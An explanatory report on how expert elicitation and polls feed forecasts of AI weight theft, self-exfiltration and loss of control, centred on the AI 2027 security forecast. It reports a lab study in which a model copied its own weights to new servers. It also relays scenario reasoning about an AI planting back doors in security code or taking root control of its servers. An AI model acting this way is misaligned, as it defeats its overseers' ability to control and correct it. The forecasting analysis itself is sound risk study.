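# Expert elicitation for AI security and loss-of-control forecasts

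## Why security and loss-of-control forecasts depend on expert judgement

Expert elicitation is a procedure for obtaining numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from people who know a field. Engineers, regulators and scientists use it when they need a number for a decision and cannot get it from measurement or statistics. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the first attempt to standardise it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in 1975 documented how it had questioned its experts and opened the process to scientific review. The commission found large differences between the experts' answers. Researchers have worked ever since on how to check and combine experts' answers, and the methods have spread from nuclear safety to volcanology, public health and banking.

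AI companies, governments and forecasters now ask questions such as how likely a foreign intelligence service is to steal a leading AI model within two years, and whether a model could copy itself out of the data centre that runs it. There are few or no public records of such events, so the published probabilities come mostly from people's judgement, sometimes that of fewer than twenty people.

### The events

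Most security forecasts concern the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains that weights attract thieves because they hold the results of the computing power, data and algorithmic work that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and some computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts weights, which give a thief a working capability at once, with research ideas, which are worth little to a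 thief who lacks the engineers and computers to exploit them.

In weight theft, an outsider or insider copies a developer's model weights without permission. In self-exfiltration, the AI system itself copies them to storage outside the servers where its developers meant it to stay. The outcome may look the same, but forecasting theft requires knowledge of attackers and defences, while forecasting self-exfiltration also requires knowledge of how models behave. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in at least one laboratory study, a model copied code and weights to new servers when it had the opportunity, after the researchers had presented the files to it as its own.

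Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, stop or correct an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use the term only when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. In their account, the system must be able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, searched the literature for a shared definition and found none. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes cases where control could be recovered, while a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count a system that operates beyond its designers' intended scope. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: "deviation", which causes some harm and is easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and can be contained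 only through costly effort; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Two people with identical expectations of the future could therefore give probabilities of 60% and 1% for "loss of control" if one had deviation in mind and the other extinction.

### RAND's five security levels

A forecast of model weight theft depends on who the attacker is and how well the developer guards the weights. Most writers on the subject describe both with a scale that RAND published in 2024. The scale defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, and each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

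| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access |
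| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge |

RAND wrote that a system at security levels SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the kind of attacker its level is meant to stop. For SL5, RAND wrote only that one could plausibly make that claim, and it judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5.

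The SL scale is a product of expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, and asked how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts then commented on the tentative scores and debated them in workshops. Because some had given ranges or remarks instead of numbers, the published scores are rounded estimates of the central opinion, not strict averages. Views converged for the weaker attackers but diverged for states. Experts also disagreed about the protection needed at the top of the SL scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The label "SL4" is therefore most uncertain in forecasts about theft by states, where it is also most needed.

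### Why past frequencies cannot supply the answer

An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting fires among many similar houses. There are almost no known thefts of model weights to count. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. It is also unclear whether to divide the count by models, companies or years of operation, and each choice gives a different rate. The rate also depends on whether the second leak is counted.

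The conditions behind any such rate also change quickly. RAND's scores describe feasibility at the time of the interviews, and RAND warned that some could shift substantially. On the attackers' side, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to Bengio and colleagues. On the defenders' side, participants in panels described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that many AI labs still had security closer to that of a university or start-up than to what their model weights required. The old rate overstates the danger if those labs improve their security and understates it if attackers improve faster.

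Secrecy is the most serious problem, because it biases the record in one direction. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. RAND concluded that an analysis of detected operations alone would systematically underestimate such attacks. Secrecy also hides the number of attempts, so an expert who correctly estimates one operation's chance of success can still badly misjudge the chance that at least one succeeds in a year. If a single operation has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent operations have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

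Secrecy also means that an event can happen without being confirmed. After an incident at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus (2026) asked whether anyone would confirm before 2027 that the "swarm" involved had taken OpenAI model weights, and 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%. A theft that stayed hidden would count as a "no", so the 7% is not an estimate of the chance that the theft took place.

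Experiments can supply only some of the missing evidence. A company can pay a team to attack its own systems, but it cannot commission a real state operation and repeat it a hundred times. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) group this problem with other questions that matter for decisions but cannot be measured directly, such as ransomware in a regional hospital or the safety of a new reactor design.

Expert judgement is still not reliable by default, and Colson and Cooke describe when to use it. It is unnecessary when people can observe the quantity, or when there is ample historical data and agreement on how to make predictions from it. It is inappropriate when a field has no relevant expertise or related measurements. It is best suited to quantities that are measurable in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. The chance that a given kind of attack gets through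 a given defence fits this description fairly well, because security professionals regularly see related attacks. Loss of control fits less well because much of it depends on what companies, governments and future AI systems do. Colson and Cooke cite risk analyst Granger Morgan's warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert assessment may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophes, but argues that analysts have other tools for uncertainty and need not ask only for probabilities.

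### Probabilities, ranges and scores

Forecasters usually give a probability for an event and a range for a quantity, such as the date of a first theft or the cost of an attack. The range is commonly given as three numbers: a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The low and high values form a 90% range.

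A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Similarly, 90% ranges should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Colson and Cooke consider an expert who gives 90% ranges for ten quantities. If three true values fall outside their ranges, that could still be bad luck, because a perfectly calibrated expert would miss three or more times with probability 0.07. The probability drops to 0.01 for four or more misses and to 0.002 for five or more.

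Skilled forecasters are well calibrated and can also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If a tenth of all companies suffer a certain kind of breach each year, someone who knows this and answers 10% for every company will be well calibrated but will not help identify the weaker companies. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, improves with both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

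Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a particular company's model weights will be stolen next year. If no theft happens, the score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. If one does, it is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The second score is much worse, but it doesn't by itself show that the forecast was bad, because events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

A single outcome can even favour the worse forecaster. Write *p* for the stated probability and *q* for the true one. The average Brier score is then

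(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term is chance, which no forecaster can remove. The first vanishes only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real belief. Suppose the true chance is 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while a rival says 1%. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the rival scores better, with 0.0001 against 0.01. When it does happen, the rival scores worse, with 0.98 against 0.81. Over many questions the rival does worse, but only slightly, averaging 0.098 against 0.090. It takes about 180 independent questions like this for the gap to exceed twice its standard error, and nobody has 180 resolved questions about the theft of frontier models. Smaller probabilities are even harder to check. If a forecast of 0.08% is right, the event should happen about once in 1,250 comparable cases.

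### Where the numbers come from and who uses them

In a poll, the organisers ask a group one or a few questions, usually once. If the poll is unweighted, they count every answer equally and don't test anyone's accuracy. A survey has a longer questionnaire and often a larger sample, and may be repeated with the same people over time. In a forecasting tournament, participants answer many questions whose outcomes later become known, and the organisers score them. In a structured elicitation, the organisers follow a written protocol to define and pilot the questions, train the experts in probability, give them feedback and combine their answers by a stated method. Only some structured elicitations, such as those that use Roger Cooke's classical model, also test the experts on questions with known answers.

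A study's size doesn't reliably show which of these it is. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five policy experts, but it followed the IDEA protocol, a structured method with discussion and anonymous estimates. The group gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project would build the first AI to speed up AI research tenfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports one wave of a larger, repeated survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments). The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the public 35%. No one can score these forecasts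 before the end of 2050 unless such an event happens first.

Governments have begun to accommodate estimates of this kind. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits signatory developers to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give these estimates as time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts, provided they state their assumptions and uncertainties. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments mandated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, also drew on research by the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2026 edition.

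In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, a risk related to those covered here. The model had become too capable for most of the relevant tests, so the finding rested mainly on the answers of 16 employees. A key question was whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning below 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this answer fits any probability from zero to a half. Five employees had at first chosen a higher answer. After Anthropic followed up with them, 15 of the 16 employees were at the lowest answer, and one had never answered the question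 directly. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

Scenario writers depend on judgement even more, because they must put dates and probabilities on events that have no precedent. In the security forecast that accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, the estimates of weight theft and self-exfiltration came from two workshop polls. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has helped to check such judgements against events by co-writing Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis of a survey in which people forecast a year of AI developments.

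## How two workshop polls became published probabilities

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes humans by the end of 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, and in February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. Romeo Dean, one of the five authors, wrote a supplement, *Security Forecast* (2025), to justify the security side of the story. For six dates, it estimates how well each company protects its weights, how good its AI is at hacking, and how likely the AI would be to succeed if it tried to take over its own servers or copy itself elsewhere. Part of the evidence came from two anonymous polls of security professionals.

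### Agreement in November 2024

The first poll took place on 16 November 2024 at an AI security workshop at FAR.Labs in Berkeley, California. Of the 30 participants, 27 responded. They marked each of three statements "agree", "neutral" or "disagree".

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state actor will most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030 | 21 (78%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (7%) |
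| No AI company will reach SL5 for its weights unless the law pushes it to and the government helps | 17 (63%) | 5 (19%) | 5 (19%) |
| If AI security became the government's top defence priority, with over $100 billion to spend, a whole frontier AI project could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 (22%) | 6 (22%) | 15 (56%) |

The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed that a theft would "most likely" happen, not the chance of a theft. A person could agree whether they put the chance at 55% or 99%. Suppose the 21 who agreed would have put it at 55%, the four neutral people at 50% and the two who disagreed at 30%. Their average would be 52%. If the 21 had 95% in mind instead, the average would be 84%, but the published result would still be 78%. If all 27 had thought the chance was 60%, agreement would have been 100%. "Neutral" could also mean either an estimate near 50% or no opinion.

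Dean called the 78% "strong consensus" and did not turn it into a probability. He took it as a sign that current security was far from able to stop a state, which is a fair reading of the respondents' views.

Sampling error is a separate problem. If the 27 respondents were a random sample from a larger population, a 95% confidence interval for the share of that population who agree would run from roughly 59% to 89%. This interval measures the opinions of people similar to those who attended, not the probability of a theft, and it would be too narrow if the respondents influenced one another or relied on the same information. The poll is much more precise about the people at the workshop. Between 70% and 80% of the 30 participants agreed or would have agreed, whatever the three who didn't respond believed.

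The announcement of the AI Security Forum's *AI Security and Global Catastrophic Risk Workshop* gives the same date and venue, so it probably describes the same event. The organisers wanted 20 to 40 people with strong backgrounds in information security, ideally from fields such as defence, finance or critical infrastructure. Participants did not need to know about AI, and the workshop was meant to introduce them to the main arguments about its catastrophic risks. Such people know how attackers get into well-defended networks, which is highly relevant to the question about theft. But professionals who give up a Saturday for such an event may worry about AI more than their colleagues, and Dean doesn't say whether they answered before or after hearing the arguments.

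### Numbers in January 2025

The second poll, held on Zoom on 23 January 2025, asked for numerical estimates, some of them probabilities and others hacking horizons. A hacking horizon is the length of hacking task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a top five-person team. Stargate is a very large computing project led by OpenAI, and Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles from professional-level competitions.

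| Question (shortened) | Poll result | What Dean used |
|---|---|---|
| Will 200 top researchers in a US government project include a foreign spy or coerced person? | 51.0% | One among 200 at OpenBrain in August 2027 |
| Will 200 in a Chinese government project? | 31.7% | None among 200 at DeepCent in August 2027 |
| Will the Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, meet SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | SL5 for OpenBrain's weights in December 2027 |
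| If a state steals US frontier weights in 2027, will the US government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | Discovery within four weeks |
| If it finds that China stole an AI that scores 100% on Cybench, will it raise security to SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | About 12 months |
| If China's AI has a one-day hacking horizon, what horizon does a US AI need to gain an extra month's lead within three months through sabotage? | 23.2 days | An advantage of 10 to 50 times |
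| What horizon does an AI in an SL4 data centre need to take root control of its server? | 271.1 days | About a year, or 3,000 hours |
| What horizon does it need to self-exfiltrate? | 303.4 days | About a year, or 3,000 hours |

Dean published only one number for each question, without the individual answers, their spread, the respondents' reasons or the rule for combining the answers. If people answered in whole numbers, the results are probably averages, because the median of a set of whole numbers is either a whole number or ends in .5, and most of these results are neither. The number of respondents is also unclear. The citation for the poll gives 10 participants and a response rate of 90%, which suggests nine answers, but an average of 41.5% is possible with ten whole-number answers and not with nine.

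For the hacking horizons, the difference between an average and a median could be very large. Ten people who all answered close to 300 days could produce an average of 303.4 days, but so would nine who said 30 days and one who said 2,764, and in that case the median would be 30 days. The average alone therefore doesn't show what a typical respondent believed.

Because the spread is missing, readers also can't calculate a sampling interval for the percentages. If the ten answers about Stargate had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the usual 95% interval around 41.5% would run from 34% to 49%. With a standard deviation of 25 points, it would run from 24% to 59%. The narrower interval would mean that the group leaned against SL5 by 2028, while the wider one would mean that ten other people from the same circles could easily have leaned the other way.

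### From answers to a story

Neither poll, as published, includes a question about the probability of weight theft, and Dean's tables don't give one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* simply has China succeed in early 2027. The statement in the November poll covered any state, any leading US company and the five years to the end of 2029, so even someone who was certain of it could have thought a Chinese theft in February 2027 unlikely. The appendices to *AI 2027* give the authors' own, far more specific account of how a theft might work: an insider's administrator credentials, 25 servers that each leak 4% of the weights, and an operation that takes less than two hours.

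The events after the theft follow the polls more closely. Respondents thought it slightly less likely than not that the US government would discover a theft within a month. Dean raised the estimate "slightly" and had the government discover it within four weeks. Respondents also gave less than even odds to SL5 at a cluster of Stargate's size before 2028. Dean raised that estimate too, so OpenBrain reaches SL5 at the end of 2027.

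Dean made both changes because AI improves very fast in the scenario and the government gets involved early, whereas the respondents were presumably answering for the world as they expected it to be. Someone who gives SL5 a 41.5% chance overall could consistently give it 70% in a world where the US government has just seen China steal the best American model. The poll had no question about that world, though, so the size of the adjustment is Dean's judgement. The scenario can also show only one outcome, so its table lists "SL5" for December 2027 and leaves out the possibility that OpenBrain fails to reach it.

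Dean allowed 12 months for reaching SL5, which is likewise only loosely related to a poll result. A 32.8% chance of success within six months suggests that reaching SL5 would probably take longer, but it is consistent with a typical time of either nine months or five years.

Dean used the poll on spies mostly as a check. If each of 200 researchers independently has the same chance of being compromised, a 51% chance of at least one spy implies a rate of about 0.36% per person. Dean started from a higher rate of 0.5%, which he compared with the share of spies on the Manhattan Project. He set the rate at OpenBrain to peak at 1% in 2026 and cited the poll to support having one spy remain there until August 2027, though a 51% chance would have supported having no spy almost as well.

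### From hacking horizons to probabilities of escape

The estimates for loss of control required more steps. Dean defined "partial subversion" as an AI gaining enough computing power to run unmonitored work, and people being unable to regain control without shutting the computers down entirely. In "full subversion" the AI also controls the power switches, so people would have to intervene physically. The January poll, which used neither term, asked when an AI could take root control, the highest level of access, of its own server. Dean treated the answer as the threshold for partial subversion.

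Dean then rounded both thresholds to a year, or 3,000 hours. He apparently counted a day as eight hours of work, since a year of eight-hour days has 2,920 hours. At that rate, the poll results were 2,169 hours for root control and 2,427 for self-exfiltration, so the rounding raised them by 38% and 24%. If the respondents meant 24-hour days, their answers were about 6,500 and 7,300 hours, more than twice Dean's figure.

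To estimate when an AI would reach the threshold, he forecast hacking ability without using the polls. He extrapolated the trend in Cybench scores and projected that they would reach 100% in December 2026. The hardest Cybench puzzle had taken the fastest human team 25 hours, but competition puzzles are chosen to be solvable, so he divided by five to get a hacking horizon of five hours. Beyond that point, he assumed that hacking ability would grow along with the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. In his forecast, OpenBrain's horizon then rises from five hours to 200,000 hours in one year.

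| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain: hacking horizon | 10 min | 50 min | 5 h | 24 h | 400 h | 200,000 h |
| OpenBrain: partial subversion | <1% | <1% | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| OpenBrain: self-exfiltration | <1% | <1% | <1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| DeepCent: hacking horizon | 6 min | 12 min | 2 h | 10 h | 100 h | 4,000 h |
| DeepCent: partial subversion | <1% | <1% | <1% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
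| DeepCent: self-exfiltration | <1% | <1% | <1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

Dean concluded that OpenBrain would pass 3,000 hours around October 2027 and DeepCent around December. The OpenBrain date hardly depends on the poll, because OpenBrain's horizon grows 500-fold between August and December, or almost fivefold a month at a steady rate. Doubling the threshold would delay the crossing by only about two weeks, and multiplying it by ten would delay it by about six. An error in the growth forecast would matter much more. DeepCent's date is more sensitive to the poll, because its horizon is only 4,000 hours in December. If the respondents meant 24-hour days, DeepCent would not reach either threshold in 2027.

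The percentages depend even more on Dean's judgment. The respondents had named the horizon at which an AI "will be able to" escape, and he took this to mean a 50% chance of success. By December, DeepCent's AI would have passed that horizon, but its data centre would have reached SL5, and the poll had asked about SL4. Dean therefore cut the AI's chance of self-exfiltration from 50% to 10%. He didn't go lower because an AI inside the data centre might notice bugs that outsiders miss, or hide back doors in security code that people had asked it to write. Lowering the estimate for stronger security makes sense, but Dean shows no calculation that leads to 10% rather than 3% or 25%.

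In the poll, the threshold for self-exfiltration was only 12% higher than the one for root control, and after rounding they were the same. Yet in the table for December 2027, OpenBrain's AI has an 80% chance of partial subversion and a 30% chance of self-exfiltration. The gap comes from Dean's judgement of how much good security would hinder an AI that tried to get its weights out. The poll gave only one point for each kind of event, which isn't enough to determine how quickly the chance of success rises on either side of it, so Dean also supplied the values for all the dates on which an AI is well short of the threshold. For August 2027, for example, when OpenBrain's horizon is less than a seventh of the 3,000-hour threshold, he put partial subversion at 30%.

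All of these figures are probabilities that an AI would succeed if it tried to self-exfiltrate. The probability that self-exfiltration happens also depends on how likely the AI is to try.

### What the authors said about their uncertainty

Dean published the November counts and the January results, and gave the original percentages in footnotes next to his adjustments, so readers can check most of the steps above. He described the forecasts as "partially informed" by the polls, wrote that many of the predictions had high uncertainty, and invited readers to disagree with the numbers.

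The polls were also a small part of the work behind the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on trends in computing and AI performance, about 25 tabletop exercises that played out the development of advanced AI, and comments from more than 100 people. They called accurate prediction of such events an "impossible task". In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project considered its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest. It thought AI could plausibly advance from research engineer to superhuman at everything up to five times slower or faster than the scenario's 2027 pace. Every probability above 1% in Dean's loss-of-control table falls in 2027.

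Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the developments the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. Dean published hacking horizons alongside his probabilities, so a reader can change the dates and keep the link between ability and success. The security levels would need a new estimate, because companies would have had longer to improve them.

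### Criticism of the theft and escape forecasts

Most critics of the theft forecast have questioned China's motives more than its abilities. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), Max Harms doubted that China would use up valuable intelligence assets to steal Agent-2 by February 2027. He thought Chinese leaders were content to follow closely behind and would rather have their spies take research ideas. Yet he expected worse information security at American companies than the scenario describes, with several spies in every major Western lab. He thought his disagreement about the theft made little difference to the overall story.

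Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, made a similar argument and credited Harms with the idea, so the two should not count as independent opinions. Gatlen reasoned that freely available models were perhaps only a year behind the best private ones, which made an early theft less worthwhile, so China might save its access for a much more powerful model. The November statement could not capture this kind of disagreement, because a respondent who thought China could steal the weights but wouldn't bother and one who thought China would try and fail would both have marked "disagree".

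Other readers thought the scenario had too few thefts. In an online discussion, one called it naive to think that China would get the weights only once or twice, particularly since it could also train a copy on a model's outputs. One of the scenario's writers replied that a second theft had been "a toss up". They left it out because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another attempt slower and harder, and because China was by then only two or three months behind and had less to gain. Another commenter, who had given feedback before publication, agreed that the security forecast left out copying through outputs but expected this to make only a moderate difference.

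Gatlen expected weaker models to attempt self-exfiltration earlier than they do in the scenario, and thought developers might catch them. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* objects that the scenario never explains why Agent-4, OpenBrain's model in late 2027, stays in its data centre when it could leave. A commenter answered that Agent-4 is busy trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Gyges replied that Agent-4 was still doing very little compared with everything else it could do. Dean's table offers a partial answer. He put the chance of a successful escape at 4% in August and 30% in December, so an attempt would probably fail.

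On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for each error readers found and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast. One reader, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, pointed out that the security tables had DeepCent reach SL3 in late 2026, while the story implied early 2027. Dean agreed that the later date was more consistent, but left the figures unchanged because the gap was small.

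## Writing a question whose answer can be checked

Part of the argument over the *AI 2027* theft forecast was about what counts as theft. Some readers wanted to include China training its own models on the outputs of American ones, which the forecast left out. Forecasters settle such points in advance with resolution rules, which state what evidence will decide whether an event happened and who will judge it. Without such rules, people who disagree about a forecast may also disagree about whether it came true.

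### What the wording has to fix

A usable question specifies the actor, the asset, the date, the threshold, the conditions and who judges the answer. The November 2024 workshop statement about a state stealing a US company's frontier weights before 2030 specified only some of these. The rules in the right-hand column are invented examples of how to supply the missing details.

| Item | In the November 2024 statement | A possible rule |
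|---|---|---|
| Actor | A state; unclear whether criminals who sell the weights to a state count | A person or group working for a state at the time of the theft |
| Asset | "Frontier" weights, with no definition | Weights of a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, owned by a company based in the US |
| Date | Theft before 2030 | Theft during 2027, public confirmation by the end of 2028 |
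| Threshold | Unclear whether a partial copy counts | A copy complete enough to run |
| Conditions | None | None, or a stated one, such as "if the company has reached SL3" |
| Who decides | Nobody | The company or a US government agency; three named judges if they disagree |

The definition of the asset matters most when an event resembles a theft. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. A politician might well call this stealing American AI, but it doesn't involve copying weights, so it shouldn't count towards a forecast of weight theft.

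Thresholds can exclude events that most people would think relevant. In the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who wanted to know whether governments would intervene in the AI market might think it should have counted, but the rule was clear enough for everyone to agree on how to apply it.

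*AI Warning Signs*, on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, took a question about self-replicating AI from Metaculus. The question's rules settle many more disputes in advance. The AI must copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030, according to credible sources, without relying on continued human control. A copy that spreads because a victim clicks a link still counts, and so does an accidental release. Manifold also requires evidence that at least one of the copies was running and had copied itself again. Traders put the chance at 82%. People could still argue over what "credible sources" means, but much less than they could over "self-replicates" alone.

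A question about what an AI can do needs different rules from one about what it has done. The title of Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) refers to a capability, which a model could demonstrate in a laboratory without spreading. Only two people had answered by February 2025, and their median date was November 2026.

Even a question's deadline can be unclear. The title of Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* has a deadline of 2033, but the market closes in 2030. A trader asked why and was told that the closing date matched the one on Metaculus. Someone forecasting from the title would allow three more years for the event than someone forecasting from the closing date.

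People can understand even a carefully worded question differently. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and other experts to define a threefold acceleration of AI progress. They based it on growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The participants' written reasons still suggested that some had understood the concept differently. Organisers who collect reasons can notice such differences, and can correct the wording if they test the question on a few people first. Dean published no reasons for either workshop poll, so readers can't tell whether the respondents had the same events in mind.

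### Attempt, success and public confirmation

A question about theft can refer to the chance that someone tries, the chance that they succeed if they try, or the chance that the public learns of a success. The last depends on both detection and disclosure, so for a single possible theft:

P(confirmed theft) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted) × P(detection if successful) × P(disclosure if detected).

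Suppose there is an 80% chance that a state tries to steal a company's weights by a certain date, and a 62.5% chance that it succeeds if it tries. The chance of a theft is then 50%. If there is a 60% chance that someone detects the theft and a 50% chance that they then disclose it, the chance of a publicly confirmed theft is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. Three experts who agreed on all these figures could still answer 80%, 50% and 15% if one was estimating the chance of an attempt, another the chance of a theft, and the third the chance of a publicly confirmed theft.

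In this example, a year without a confirmed theft would be only weak evidence that the weights were safe. The chance of no confirmation is 85%, which includes a 35% chance that a theft took place and stayed hidden. Someone who started at 50% should therefore lower the probability of a theft only to 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85).

An organiser who scored experts on confirmed thefts would also penalise anyone who had forecast actual thefts instead. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, while a forecast of 15% would average 0.13, which is better, if the figures above were right. The expert who said 50% may know as much about hacking as the one who said 15%, but have forgotten that thefts can be kept secret.

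The disagreements about *AI 2027* are easier to follow when the chances of an attempt, success, detection and public confirmation are kept separate. Harms and Gatlen doubted that China would attempt to steal Agent-2 so early, because they doubted it would want to. RAND's feasibility scores concern whether an attempt would succeed. The 46.9% in the January 2025 poll was for detection by the US government within a month. It can't be used as the chance of public confirmation, because a government could detect a theft and keep it secret for years.

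A company deciding how much to spend on security needs to know the 50%, but only the 15% can be scored from public information. The organisers could ask for each factor separately, which is also how models that split a risk into several steps begin. They would then have at least one number to check, and could see which factor the experts disagreed about. To score the other factors, they could appoint judges with access to classified or company information, though outsiders would have to trust the judges.

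### Questions about stolen weights on forecasting sites

Public forecasting sites have tried several ways of writing checkable questions about weight theft. In *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), Metaculus asked forecasters how likely it was that the weights of Meta's OPT-175B would become public through a leak or hack by 2023. Anyone could have checked the answer by looking for the files. But the answer would have stayed "no" if a spy had stolen the weights and kept them secret.

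Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system* is much broader, covering theft or leakage of the weights of any AI system from a frontier lab before 2030. Taken literally, it would count an employee's accidental upload of a small, outdated model. Metaculus asked forecasters for their own probability and their guess at the crowd's median. The question also appears in Metaculus' later list, *Forecasting AI Futures*.

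Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI* sets thresholds for the amount of computation used to train the model, and they rise for later years. These thresholds exclude small models better than the word "frontier" does. Metaculus wrote the lowest one as "10e26", which in standard computer notation means 10 × 10²⁶, or 10²⁷. Many readers will take it as 10²⁶, so two forecasters could have thresholds in mind that differ by a factor of ten.

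Other questions depend on someone making an accusation or admission. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* requires a public attribution before 2030 (UTC) and lists criteria for what makes an actor Russian. A false accusation might satisfy such a rule, while a theft that nobody traced to Russia would not. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights* requires Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic to disclose a cyberattack and say that it believes the attacker stole a proprietary model's weights. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access to a preview of Claude Mythos, but access alone would not meet the rule because a person can use a model without having its weights.

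| Event (shortened) | Source | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B's weights become public through a leak or hack by 2023 | Metaculus | At close, January 2023 | 57 | 1%; resolved "no" |
| Theft or leak of any frontier lab's weights before 2030 | Metaculus | December 2024 | 6 | 57% (guess at crowd: 65%) |
| The same | Metaculus | October 2025 | 7 | 68% (guess at crowd: 65%) |
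| One of four companies discloses a theft of its weights before 2027 | Manifold | May 2026 | Market price | 41% |
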